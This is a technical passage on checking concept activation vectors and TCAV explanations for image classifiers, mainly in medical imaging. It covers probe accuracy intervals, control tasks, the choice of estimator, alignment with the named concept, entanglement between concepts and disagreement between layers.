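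The analyst can repeatedly shuffle the labels, rerun the whole procedure and record the accuracy. These accuracies should centre on 50 per cent, and their spread shows how high an accuracy luck alone can produce. With 40 balanced test examples, random guessing gives an accuracy between 35 and 65 per cent about 96 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 62 per cent is no reason to believe that the network encodes the concept. If the shuffled results centre well above 50 per cent, the procedure has a fault, such as selecting activations using the test labels before the split.

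### How precise the accuracy is

Suppose a probe classifies 30 of 40 held-out examples correctly. The Wilson interval gives a range of true accuracies that are compatible with this result. For an observed accuracy p, a test set of n examples and a confidence level of 95 per cent, where z = 1.96, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p = 0.75 and n = 40. The middle of the interval is (0.75 + 0.048) / 1.096 = 0.728. The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(0.00469 + 0.00060) / 1.096 = 0.130. The interval therefore runs from about 0.60 to 0.86.

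The interval runs from 0.60, where a probe barely detects the concept, to 0.86, where it detects it well. It also covers both averages that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues reported, 81 per cent for ordinary probes and 74 per cent for probes not trained on the concept. With 40 test examples for a single concept, an analyst could not tell such probes apart by their accuracy. Cross-validation over 100 examples narrows the interval to about 0.66 to 0.82, and narrowing it to five points either way takes roughly 290 examples. These figures assume independent examples. If the 40 images come from only 20 patients, or if the five probes in a cross-validation share most of their training data, the real uncertainty is larger.

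If wrong labels in the test set are random, they distort the measured accuracy predictably. Let A be the true accuracy and r the share of test labels that are wrong. The probe appears to be right when it and the label are both right or both wrong.

Apparent accuracy = A(1 − r) + (1 − A)r

With A = 0.90 and r = 0.1, the result is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A perfect probe would appear to score 0.90, and a probe that guesses would still score 0.50. Solving for A gives the correction:

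A = (apparent accuracy − r) / (1 − 2r)

If a tenth of the labels in the 40-example test set are wrong, the observed 0.75 corresponds to a true accuracy of about 0.81, and the interval widens from 0.60–0.86 to 0.62–0.95. The correction removes the bias but adds no information, and it makes the estimate depend on the label error rate r, which is usually a guess.

r must be calculated for the test set, not for the whole collection it came from. In the previous section's example of two dermatologists, r was 20 per cent for the whole collection but about 27 per cent for a balanced test set. The correction also fails when label noise is systematic, because a probe that has learned the labeller's habitual errors can appear more accurate than it is, rather than less.

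### Control tasks

A probe may succeed because the activations present the concept clearly, or because the probe is flexible enough to work the answer out from other information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to distinguish these cases. They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word of a sentence as a list of numbers, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control task, they assigned a random category to every word in the vocabulary, so if "cat" was assigned "adverb", it was labelled an adverb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

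| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which often indicates its part of speech.

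Control tasks work for text because words from the training set occur again in the test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs. If every image gets its own random label, no probe can do better than chance on new images, however flexible it is, and selectivity is the accuracy minus 50 points. A useful control for images assigns random labels to something that appears in both the training and test sets, such as the patient, the hospital or the camera.

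*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies such controls to probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks any other link between a state and its label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

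Both controls also work when a collection of lesions from several hospitals is too small to hold one hospital out. Assigning each hospital a random label tests whether the activations reveal where a photograph comes from. Shuffling the real streak labels within each hospital shows how much accuracy a probe can get from differences in how common streaks are across hospitals. Only accuracy beyond this baseline counts as evidence that the network encodes streaks. Similarly, assigning each patient a random label shows whether images of the same patient are in both the training and test sets.

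Hewitt and Liang's proposal has met strong objections, mainly about using selectivity to choose a probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and the activations encoding it. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

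I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average prediction error, measured in the same units. Every probe gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, the analyst should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for unknown words, so maximising selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly. They see no reason to penalise memorising, because knowing a language partly means having memorised its words.

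Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by their argument, a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network. Processing can only lose information, so a network's activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. The same is true for images, where anything the activations contain about irregular streaks was already in the photograph. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave open how to do so.

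*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more practical problem. Its probe, which obtains answers by prompting a language model, reached 74.48 per cent on a Hewitt and Liang-style control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same study indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels guarantee that only the probe can solve a control task. If the activations make words easy to identify, they supply most of what the control task requires, so low selectivity partly reflects the network.

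Much of this dispute matters less for CAVs, because TCAV needs a single direction and the probe therefore has to be linear, even if another kind would be better in principle. If a flexible probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the information is present, but not in a form that a CAV can represent. The objection from *Probing via Prompting* even helps the analyst when the control concerns hospitals or patients. High control accuracy then means that the activations identify the source of the image, and the analyst needs that warning whether the probe or the network is responsible.

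### Different estimators of the direction

Analysts can compute a CAV in several ways. Logistic regression finds the weights that make the training labels most probable, and a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. Both methods are designed to separate examples, and the CAV is a by-product. The difference of means subtracts one group's average from the other's and is not designed to separate examples.

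Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the difference of means a Pattern-CAV. FastCAV gives the same direction (see the previous section). It needs only a sum over the examples and has no settings to tune. Schmalwasser and colleagues found it 46 times as fast as a support vector machine on average, and up to 64 times. Speed matters to analysts with little data because checking an explanation usually means computing the CAV many times.

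Schmalwasser and colleagues also derived conditions under which FastCAV and a classifier agree. The activations of both groups must be normally distributed, the groups must be the same size, and within each group the activations must be uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. They call these assumptions strong, and the last is the least realistic. Neighbouring activations in a network tend to rise and fall together, for instance when a photograph is brighter or sharper, and a classifier can use these correlations.

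### How noise tilts a classifier

Neuroscientists encountered this problem before researchers in explainable AI did. They train linear classifiers to distinguish mental states in brain recordings, then use the weights to identify the brain regions involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that these classifiers can give large weights to measurements that contain no information about the mental state, so a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

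Their simplest example carries over directly to a layer with two activations. Let s be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and let e be noise that affects both activations, such as the brightness of the photograph:

a₁ = s + e

a₂ = e

Only a₁ responds to the concept. Four images are enough to show what happens.

| Image | Concept | e | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ − a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
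| 1 | Present | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Present | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Absent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Absent | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The activation a₁ alone cannot separate the groups, because image 4 has a higher value than image 1. Subtracting a₂ from a₁ cancels the noise and leaves exactly s, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). The average activations are (4.5, 3.5) with the concept and (3.5, 3.5) without it, so the difference of means is (1, 0). The weights (1, −1) are best for detecting the concept, while (1, 0) describes how the activations change when the concept appears. TCAV needs (1, 0) because it measures how such a change affects the class output.

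The 45-degree angle between the two vectors can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the class output is a₁ + 2a₂, so its gradient is (1, 2) for every input. When the concept appears, a₁ rises and so does the output. Along (1, 0), the sensitivity is 1 and the TCAV score is correctly 1. Along (1, −1), the vector from a classifier with 100 per cent accuracy, the sensitivity is 1 − 2 = −1 and the score is 0, so the concept appears to count against the class in every image.

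Haufe and colleagues distinguish forward models, which describe how the data arise from the concept, from backward models, which recover the concept from the data. Classifiers are backward models. For two groups with normal distributions and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations vary together, the best linear classifier is:

w = Σ⁻¹ (mean of concept examples − mean of reference examples)

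The factor Σ⁻¹ causes the tilt. If each activation in the example also has separate noise, the classifier becomes (1, −v/(v + u)), where v is the variance of the shared noise and u is the variance of the separate noise. The tilt is zero with no shared noise, 27 degrees when the two variances are equal, and 39 degrees when v is four times u.

Other noise can tilt the classifier further. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, the groups differ only in the first of two measurements, yet the best classifier has weights (1, 2), so it gives twice as much weight to the measurement with no signal. The weighted sum correlates with the correct label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first measurement alone and 0.04 for the second. Multiplying the weights by Σ corrects the tilt and gives (1, 0). However, an analyst with 100 examples and thousands of activations can't estimate Σ reliably, while the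 difference of means doesn't require it.

The difference of means averages out only noise that is unrelated to the concept. It still picks up anything that tends to occur with the concept in the concept set. With few examples, even this unrelated noise does not average out completely, and it shifts the direction by chance.

### Testing the estimators against a known direction

Pahde and colleagues tested whether the tilt matters in real networks, using concepts they created themselves so that they would know the true directions. They wrote a timestamp into 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 skin images. They also brightened 20 per cent of the images in one age group of a collection of hand X-rays used to estimate children's bone age. A third collection consisted of artificial birds in ten classes. One part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, defined each class,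 and all other parts were chosen at random. For each concept, they could produce the same image with and without it, and they took the change in the activations as the true direction.

In every convolutional layer of VGG16, one of three image classifiers tested, the difference of means gave a CAV closer to the true direction than a support vector machine did. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so an analyst who compared the two by accuracy would have picked the worse CAV. This comparison somewhat favours the difference of means because the true direction is itself a difference between activations, but two further experiments are less open to that criticism.

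The bird networks have to rely on the part that defines each class, since nothing else distinguishes the classes. A correct TCAV analysis should therefore give a score far from 0.5. With the difference of means, every score was 0 or 1 for all three networks. With the classifiers, the scores fell short of these extremes for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and in some cases noise made the overall sensitivity to a defining wing negative. All estimators gave perfect scores for ResNet18, so the choice of estimator does not always matter.

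In the other experiment, Pahde and colleagues used the CAVs to repair networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp or the brightness. They trained each network further with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV, then added the artefact to every test image. A network that no longer relied on the artefact should still classify these images correctly. If the CAV points the wrong way, the penalty reduces the network's sensitivity to something else, and the network continues to misclassify the images.

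| Network | Artefact | Uncorrected | Support vector machine | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp (skin) | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| VGG16 | Brightness (hand) | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet18 | Timestamp (skin) | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| ResNet18 | Brightness (hand) | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp (skin) | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness (hand) | 46% | 50% | 61% |

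The difference of means did better in five of the six cases, and by a wide margin for VGG16 with the timestamp. In that case, a heat-map method attributed 62 per cent of the relevance to the timestamp before the correction, 55 per cent after a correction with the support vector machine and 26 per cent after one with the difference of means. The correction reduced accuracy in some cases. On skin images without the timestamp, the accuracy of ResNet18 fell from 84 per cent to 76 per cent with the difference of means and to 82 per cent with the support vector machine. For sticking plasters, an artefact that occurs naturally in skin images, the estimators differed little in accuracy on ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, which had hardly relied on the plasters before the correction.

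These artefacts are easier to probe for than clinical concepts, because a timestamp looks the same in every image, whereas irregular streaks vary and tend to occur with other signs of melanoma. The experiments therefore support using the difference of means when the data has ordinary noise, but they provide little evidence about concepts that are correlated with others.

Classifiers have a second weakness, which analysts can largely avoid: the direction they find can be wrong when activations have different scales. Suppose a concept raises two activations equally, in the direction (1, 1), and a classifier correctly finds (1, 1). If the first activation had a scale ten times as large, the concept would move the activations along (10, 1). Logistic regression without regularisation would divide the first weight by ten, giving (0.1, 1), which is 79 degrees from the concept's direction. Pahde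 and colleagues found that rescaling the activations before training brought the classifiers closer to the true direction, though still not as close as the difference of means. They add that analysts often skip this step.

They also say that a classifier is the better choice when the purpose is to decide whether a concept is present in an image, as in a post-hoc CBM, because separation matters most there. For a TCAV analysis, it makes sense to use both methods, with a regularised classifier to judge whether the network encodes the concept and the difference of means as the CAV. The accuracy then belongs to a different vector from the one used to compute the TCAV score, and anyone reporting both should say so. A large angle between the two vectors suggests shared noise or too few examples, and is a reason to compute the score with each.

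### Concepts that come as measurements

Some clinical concepts are quantities, such as the size of cell nuclei or the curvature of blood vessels in the retina. Turning them into "present" and "absent" requires a cut-off and discards information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, use linear regression instead. For a measurement c(x) and the activations f(x), they fit:

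c(x) = v · f(x) + error

The vector v, a regression concept vector, points in the direction in which the predicted measurement increases fastest. It takes the place of the CAV in the sensitivity formula. Since there are no classes, the coefficient of determination R² replaces probe accuracy:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

An R² of 1 on unseen data means perfect prediction, 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative value means it does worse. Graziani and colleagues tested this measure on handwritten digits. R² was 0.91 to 0.95 for the digits' area, perimeter and elongation, and zero or less when random numbers replaced the measurements. Similarly, a classifier trained on shuffled labels should have an accuracy of 50 per cent.

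Graziani and colleagues' main medical example is a network that recognises tumour tissue in breast biopsies with 92 per cent accuracy. They measured the nuclei in 300 image patches in which people had outlined each nucleus by hand. In the last layer they examined, R² for nuclear area was 0.46 with all activations and 0.60 after pooling, which kept only the highest value of each feature across the image. For one measure of texture, R² rose from 0.50 to 0.70. Using fewer activations reduces the risk of overfitting, but in one early layer pooling lowered R² for area from 0.32 to zero. They dropped two measures of shape because their R² was low and varied widely between repetitions. A report on a concept set of this size should include such failures, since a reader who sees only the successful concepts can't tell how many the analyst tried.

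Regularisation also helped. The second application was a network that grades retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. There, ridge regression raised R² for vessel diameter from 0.54 to 0.63 without pooling and from 0.73 to 0.81 with it. These values are probably somewhat too high, because the concept images came from the network's own training data and included only healthy and clearly diseased eyes, leaving out the intermediate grade. Vessels differ between the two groups, so a vector that only separates sick from healthy eyes would still predict vessel diameter to some extent. Calculating R² within each group, as the same researchers had done in earlier work, guards against this effect.

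Adjusted R² penalises regressions with many variables. With 300 patches and 64 pooled activations in the first layer, the adjustment lowered R² from 0.34 to 0.16 for nuclear area and from 0.24 to 0.04 for contrast. When the activations outnumber the examples, adjusted R² is no longer valid, and the regression can be evaluated only by testing it on unseen patients.

Regression concept vectors are backward models in Haufe and colleagues' sense because they predict the measurement from the activations, so shared noise tilts them as it tilts a classifier. The formula that Pahde and colleagues use for the difference of means can avoid this problem. It fits each activation separately as a linear function of the label, and the slopes form the CAV. These slopes equal the difference of means when the label is 0 or 1. Replacing the label with a measurement such as nuclear area gives the average change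 in each activation as the nuclei get larger.

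## Checking that the direction stands for the named concept

A probe can be accurate on new patients without having learned the named concept. For example, a probe for "horse" that actually detects grass also succeeds on held-out images, because they come from the same collection. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately built probes with this kind of fault to measure how much it would reduce their accuracy.

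### Probes that never saw the concept

They used ResNet50, trained to sort everyday photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, and images of 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each kind of object, they took four steps:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run this probe on further images without the object until it has wrongly accepted 50 of them.
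3. Train a second probe to tell these 50 false positives from the 50 images without the object in step 1.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 images with the object and 100 without it.

The second probe for "horse" is therefore trained without any horses. Probes trained this way had an average accuracy of 74 per cent, close to the ordinary probes' 81 per cent. The two CAVs for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (an angle of about 52 degrees), while the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44. From the similarity between each object's two CAVs, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. The false positives suggested that the "building" probe responded to sky and the "car" probe to roads and buildings.

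The experiment shows that a probe can do well without any examples of the concept. It is weaker evidence about where an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from, because step 2 selects images by their position along the first CAV, so the second CAV is likely to resemble the first. If the first CAV responded only to the shape of a horse, its false positives might be cows and large dogs. A probe trained on them would recover much of the same direction and recognise many horses without relying on grass. The false positives for "dog" pointed to features of living animals in general, which dogs do have. An analyst can measure how much a probe depends on the background only by changing it.

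### Moving the object to another background

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of alignment. For **hard accuracy**, they keep the object in each test image, replace everything around it with a random image that does not contain the concept, and measure the probe's accuracy again. For example, a horse probe that relies on pasture in the background should fail when the horse is shown in a kitchen.

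The **segmentation score** measures where in the image the probe finds its evidence. At each position in the layer's grid, the analyst multiplies the activations by the CAV's weights and adds up the results. This gives a map of how much each part of the image contributed to the answer "present". The score compares the map with the object's outline:

segmentation score = (positive contributions inside the outline) / (all positive contributions)

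**Augmentation robustness** measures how far the activations move along the CAV when the image changes but the concept stays. The changes include mirroring the image, removing its colour, adding noise and replacing the background. If Δ is the resulting change in the activations and v is a CAV of length 1, then:

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δ| / ‖Δ‖

A value of 1 means the change is at right angles to the CAV. The table shows the results for probes trained with 50 concept examples. A segmentation probe learns to reproduce the object's outline. A mixed probe averages a classifier's CAV with a segmentation probe's. The pooled versions give each feature the same weight at every position in the image.

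| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 83% | 55% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Classifier, pooled | 85% | 57% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | 80% | 54% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Segmentation | 63% | 59% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 73% | 61% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
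| Mixed | 83% | 57% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Mixed, pooled | 85% | 59% | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the new backgrounds cut the ordinary classifier's lead over guessing from 33 points to 5. Some of the loss may come from the artificial look of the pasted images, which can disturb the activations even when a probe relies only on the object. But the unpooled segmentation probe lost only four points, so the objects remained detectable to some extent. The test with new backgrounds gives better evidence of misalignment than the probes trained on false positives do, and this evidence applies to every type of probe, since even the best reached only 61 per cent.

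The other two measures are useful mainly for comparing probes. Evidence spread evenly over the image would give a segmentation score equal to the object's share of the area, so 0.16 could be good for a cup and bad for a building. A random direction would score about 0.997 for robustness, because almost any two directions in a layer with 100,000 activations are nearly at right angles, so a value that looks high can still be poor. At a robustness of 0.94, a new background moves the activations about 25 times as far along the classifier's CAV as along a random direction.

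The background is only one example of something that usually accompanies a concept. Irregular streaks usually appear in melanomas, and a dermatologist can't cut them out and paste them onto a benign lesion. The analyst can instead collect images in which the usual companion is missing, such as benign lesions with irregular streaks, and measure the probe's accuracy on them separately. A few images can be enough to reveal a large drop. If a probe that is right 80 per cent of the time overall gets only 10 of 20 such images right, the Wilson interval runs from 0.30 to 0.70, which excludes 0.80.

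Pictures of what a CAV responds to can suggest which accompanying features to test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images whose activations point along the CAV as closely as possible, and those for "car" contained vegetation and road. Maps of the evidence for "building" often highlighted an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Pooling reduced this effect. The researchers note that people usually examine directions that an algorithm has discovered on its own, since these have no name yet, but rarely question a CAV that already has a label.

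### Why more examples do not always help

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the number of concept examples from 10 to 250. The classifiers and segmentation probes became steadily more accurate with more examples. The difference of means was already accurate with few examples and hardly improved. With 10 examples, it gave almost the same direction as the classifier, but with 50 the two directions were less similar.

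The difference-of-means formula explains the lack of improvement. Suppose 99 per cent of the horse images and 30 per cent of the reference images show grass. The CAV contains 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69 times the activations that grass produces, and collecting ten times as many images from the same source would not change that figure. A classifier can learn from the rare images of a horse on a beach that grass is not required, but such images barely change the average. With more examples, the difference-of-means CAVs for different objects even became more alike, and their robustness fell.

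Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means when concept examples are scarce and a classifier when they are plentiful. This qualifies Pahde and colleagues' case for the difference of means. With a small concept set, the analyst can reduce the influence of grass more by choosing the images than by changing the estimator. If grass is equally common among the concept and reference examples, the difference is zero.

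### Overlap with other named concepts

A CAV can also pick up another concept that the analyst wants to test separately. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if it gives higher values to images that show the second concept than to images that do not:

v · a(with the second concept) > v · a(without it)

Their definition requires this for every pair of images. In practice, they compare the two distributions or calculate the cosine similarity between the CAVs.

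The misleading score for "red" described at the start came from Elements, a synthetic dataset designed for such tests. Each image contains four objects, and the classes are combinations of colour, shape and texture. A network can classify these images accurately only if it uses these properties correctly, so researchers know which explanations are correct. When all combinations were equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity, and "red" did not score high for "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs were slightly similar, which was enough to give "red" a high score for that class.

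A slight overlap can have such a large effect because TCAV counts signs. The CAV for "red" can be split into a part along the CAV for "triangle" and a part p at right angles to it:

v(red) = p + c · v(triangle)

Suppose the unit vector for "red" equals c times the unit vector for "triangle" plus a perpendicular part p, so that c is the cosine similarity of the two directions. If the class output does not respond to p, the sensitivity to "red" is c times the sensitivity to "triangle". For any positive c, whether 0.9 or 0.1, the two sensitivities then have the same sign in every image, so the two concepts get the same TCAV score. In a real network, the response to p is not exactly zero and can outweigh the "triangle" term when c is very small. Still, a low cosine similarity does not guarantee that a neighbouring concept has no influence on the score.

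The overlap may have come from the network, the concept set or both. In this version, the images for "red" showed only red triangles because they were limited to combinations allowed in the training data. A probe trained on them could not have separated colour from shape, even if the network represented the two separately. An analyst who finds two overlapping CAVs should therefore first look for concept examples that break the link, such as red squares.

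Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show that the concept set alone can make a network appear to rely on a concept it has not learned to use. They trained a skin cancer network on images that did not contain the outline of a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on that artefact. They then added the artefact to the melanoma images used for the analysis, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, a linear probe gave the artefact more importance, up to 12 per cent of the total for 18 concepts and classes. Two kinds of CAV also gave it high scores throughout.

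ICON analyses all concepts together with the class. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the others, and how much remains unexplained. In the last two layers of the clean network, it attributed less than 1 per cent of the variation to the microscope artefact. Across networks trained to rely on the artefact to different degrees, the artefact's share of the output rose from about zero to 43 per cent. In simulations with known answers, ICON's error stopped falling at about 250 images, whereas the closest competitor needed about 5,000 to reach the same error in one layer.

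ICON needs images labeled for all the concepts, which small medical collections often lack. It also attributes variation shared by two concepts to the stronger one. This prevents false alarms, but if a network uses two signs that nearly always occur together, the weaker one may appear unimportant.

Another approach is to push the CAVs apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with photographs of celebrities, in which neckties and moustaches often occur together. When they moved an image generator's activations along the CAV for "necktie", the person in the picture also acquired a moustache and glasses. They then computed all the CAVs jointly, with a penalty for any pair not at right angles:

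loss = (error of the individual CAVs) + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix, so the penalty is zero when all CAVs are at right angles to each other. With the new CAV, the generator added the necktie while changing far less of anything else. On average, the CAVs separated images with and without their concepts almost as well as before, provided α was not too large. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

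Forcing CAVs to be at right angles to each other is easy, but it does not guarantee that each one matches its concept. The penalty covers only the concepts on the list, so a CAV for "horse" can be at right angles to every other CAV and still point towards grass if grass is not labelled. There is also no reason for the directions for beards and moustaches to be unrelated if the network treats them as related. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of computing CAVs and found that the usual classification measures are poor guides to entanglement and side effects. A linear support vector machine separated the images well and gave CAVs close to right angles, but removing its direction from the activations still changed the network's performance on images without the concept. The study used 500 positive and 500 negative examples to get stable CAVs, far more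 than most medical concept sets contain.

### Position in the image

Convolutional networks, the most common type in medical imaging, arrange a layer's activations in a grid that roughly follows the layout of the image. An ordinary CAV has a separate weight for each feature at each position, so if all the striped objects in a concept set happen to be on the left, the CAV stands for "stripes on the left".

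Nicolson and colleagues make this visible with spatial norms, which measure the size of the CAV's weights at each position in the grid:

spatial norm at (row, column) = √(sum of the squared weights of all features at that position)

Positions with a norm near zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity. For stripes on an ImageNet network, the norms were uniform when the researchers averaged them over many CAVs with different random reference images, but each individual CAV had its own uneven pattern. A single CAV can therefore weight one part of the image more heavily for reasons that neither the concept nor the concept examples explain.

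Pooling removes the problem, and in the table above, accuracy and hard accuracy stayed the same or rose with pooling for every type of probe. But pooling also removes information about position from the CAV, which is a disadvantage for concepts that depend on position, such as the dark corners that some instruments leave in skin images. For these concepts, the analyst can keep the positions and randomly flip the concept images so that the CAV does not favour one side by accident.

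### Disagreement between layers

The analyst has to choose a layer, and the choice can change the result. In an Elements network, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although the probes for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer tested. In an ImageNet network, stripes appeared to count in favour of "tiger" and "leopard" in the last layer tested but to have no effect in earlier ones, although the probes for stripes were at least 96 per cent accurate throughout.

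Nicolson and colleagues explain why we should expect such disagreement. Two CAVs from different layers mean the same thing only if, for every input, adding the first to the earlier layer's activations has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's. Suppose the later layer keeps positive activations and sets negative ones to zero, as many layers do, and the concept lowers an activation by 2. An activation of 3 then falls to 1 in the later layer, a change of −2, but an activation of 1 falls to 0, a change of −1. No single step in the later layer matches both inputs. Nicolson and colleagues proved that an exact match requires the layers in between to act as a linear function, apart from a possible periodic part, and neural networks need to be nonlinear to be useful.

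CAVs for the same concept in different layers matched each other better than random directions did, but never perfectly. Synthetic images produced from the CAVs for "car" suggest how they differ, with box-like shapes from earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars from later ones. Scores from two layers therefore reflect somewhat different versions of the concept.

To measure how often this affects the conclusion, Nicolson and colleagues calculated the share of layers, q, in which the TCAV score is higher than the average score of random CAVs:

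layer agreement = |2q − 1|

The result is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Mean agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Agreement of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

If the eight layers in the ImageNet test had fallen on either side at random, the mean would have been about 0.27, so the layers mostly agree. However, for about one pair in seven on ImageNet and almost one in four on Elements, an analyst who tested only one layer would have had a considerable chance of reporting the result found in the minority of layers.

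High probe accuracy doesn't show that a layer is the right one, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested layers with a concept whose related classes were known. ImageNet includes more than 100 breeds of dog, so a CAV for "dog" should favour those classes. In their chosen layer, it did so for about 70 per cent of the images, compared with about 50 per cent for most unrelated classes. In several late layers, the CAV didn't clearly favour dogs. Probes usually become more accurate in later layers, so the researchers suspect that the CAVs there are poorly aligned with the concept. Nicolson and colleagues advise against using a final layer with no nonlinear step after it, because the gradient is then the same for every input and the TCAV score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1.

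*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) treats the disagreement between layers as a defect to remove. The method merges the CAVs from several layers into one vector and converts it back into a CAV for each layer. The merging step is trained to reduce the variance of the TCAV scores between layers, with a second loss term that keeps the CAVs close to the originals. The scores do become more consistent, but this agreement isn't evidence of alignment, because the training enforces it. Enforcing agreement can also hide a real difference between layers. Rane and colleagues found the microscope artefact in the early layers of both their clean network and a network that relied on the artefact, because any early layer encodes what is in the picture. The artefact then disappeared in the clean network but persisted up to the output in the other.

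### The melanoma network

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to the melanoma network described at the start. They had trained this network, a ResNet50, further on skin images, and it ranked a melanoma above a benign lesion 91 per cent of the time. The clinical concepts came from a separate collection in which experts had labelled 12 signs. The researchers themselves labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which have no diagnostic value but could mislead a network. From the 70 images per concept, they computed 30 CAVs, each with a different random set of reference examples.

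The probes for the clinical signs were 50 to 65 per cent accurate when random lesion images were the reference. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) suggests that the signs were so common in the collection that many reference images showed them too. This cannot fully explain the low accuracy. If a share s of the reference images shows the sign, a perfect probe still has an apparent accuracy of 1 − s/2, so a limit of 65 per cent would require 70 per cent of all lesions to show the sign. The regular and irregular forms of a sign cannot both be that common, because their labels exclude each other. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when images labelled "absent" were the reference. For dark corners, dark borders and rulers, it was 80 to 90 per cent.

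The medically plausible TCAV scores looked similar with either reference, and many agreed across layers. So probes that barely beat guessing produced a similar explanation to the more accurate ones.

For the similarities between CAVs that raised doubts about these scores, Nicolson reports the following values in one layer for the regular (or typical) and irregular (or atypical) forms of each sign:

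| Sign | Similarity of the two forms, random reference | Similarity of the two forms, "absent" reference |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular structures | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Pigmentation | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Dots and globules | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Streaks | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pigment network | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Same concept, repeated | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.43 |

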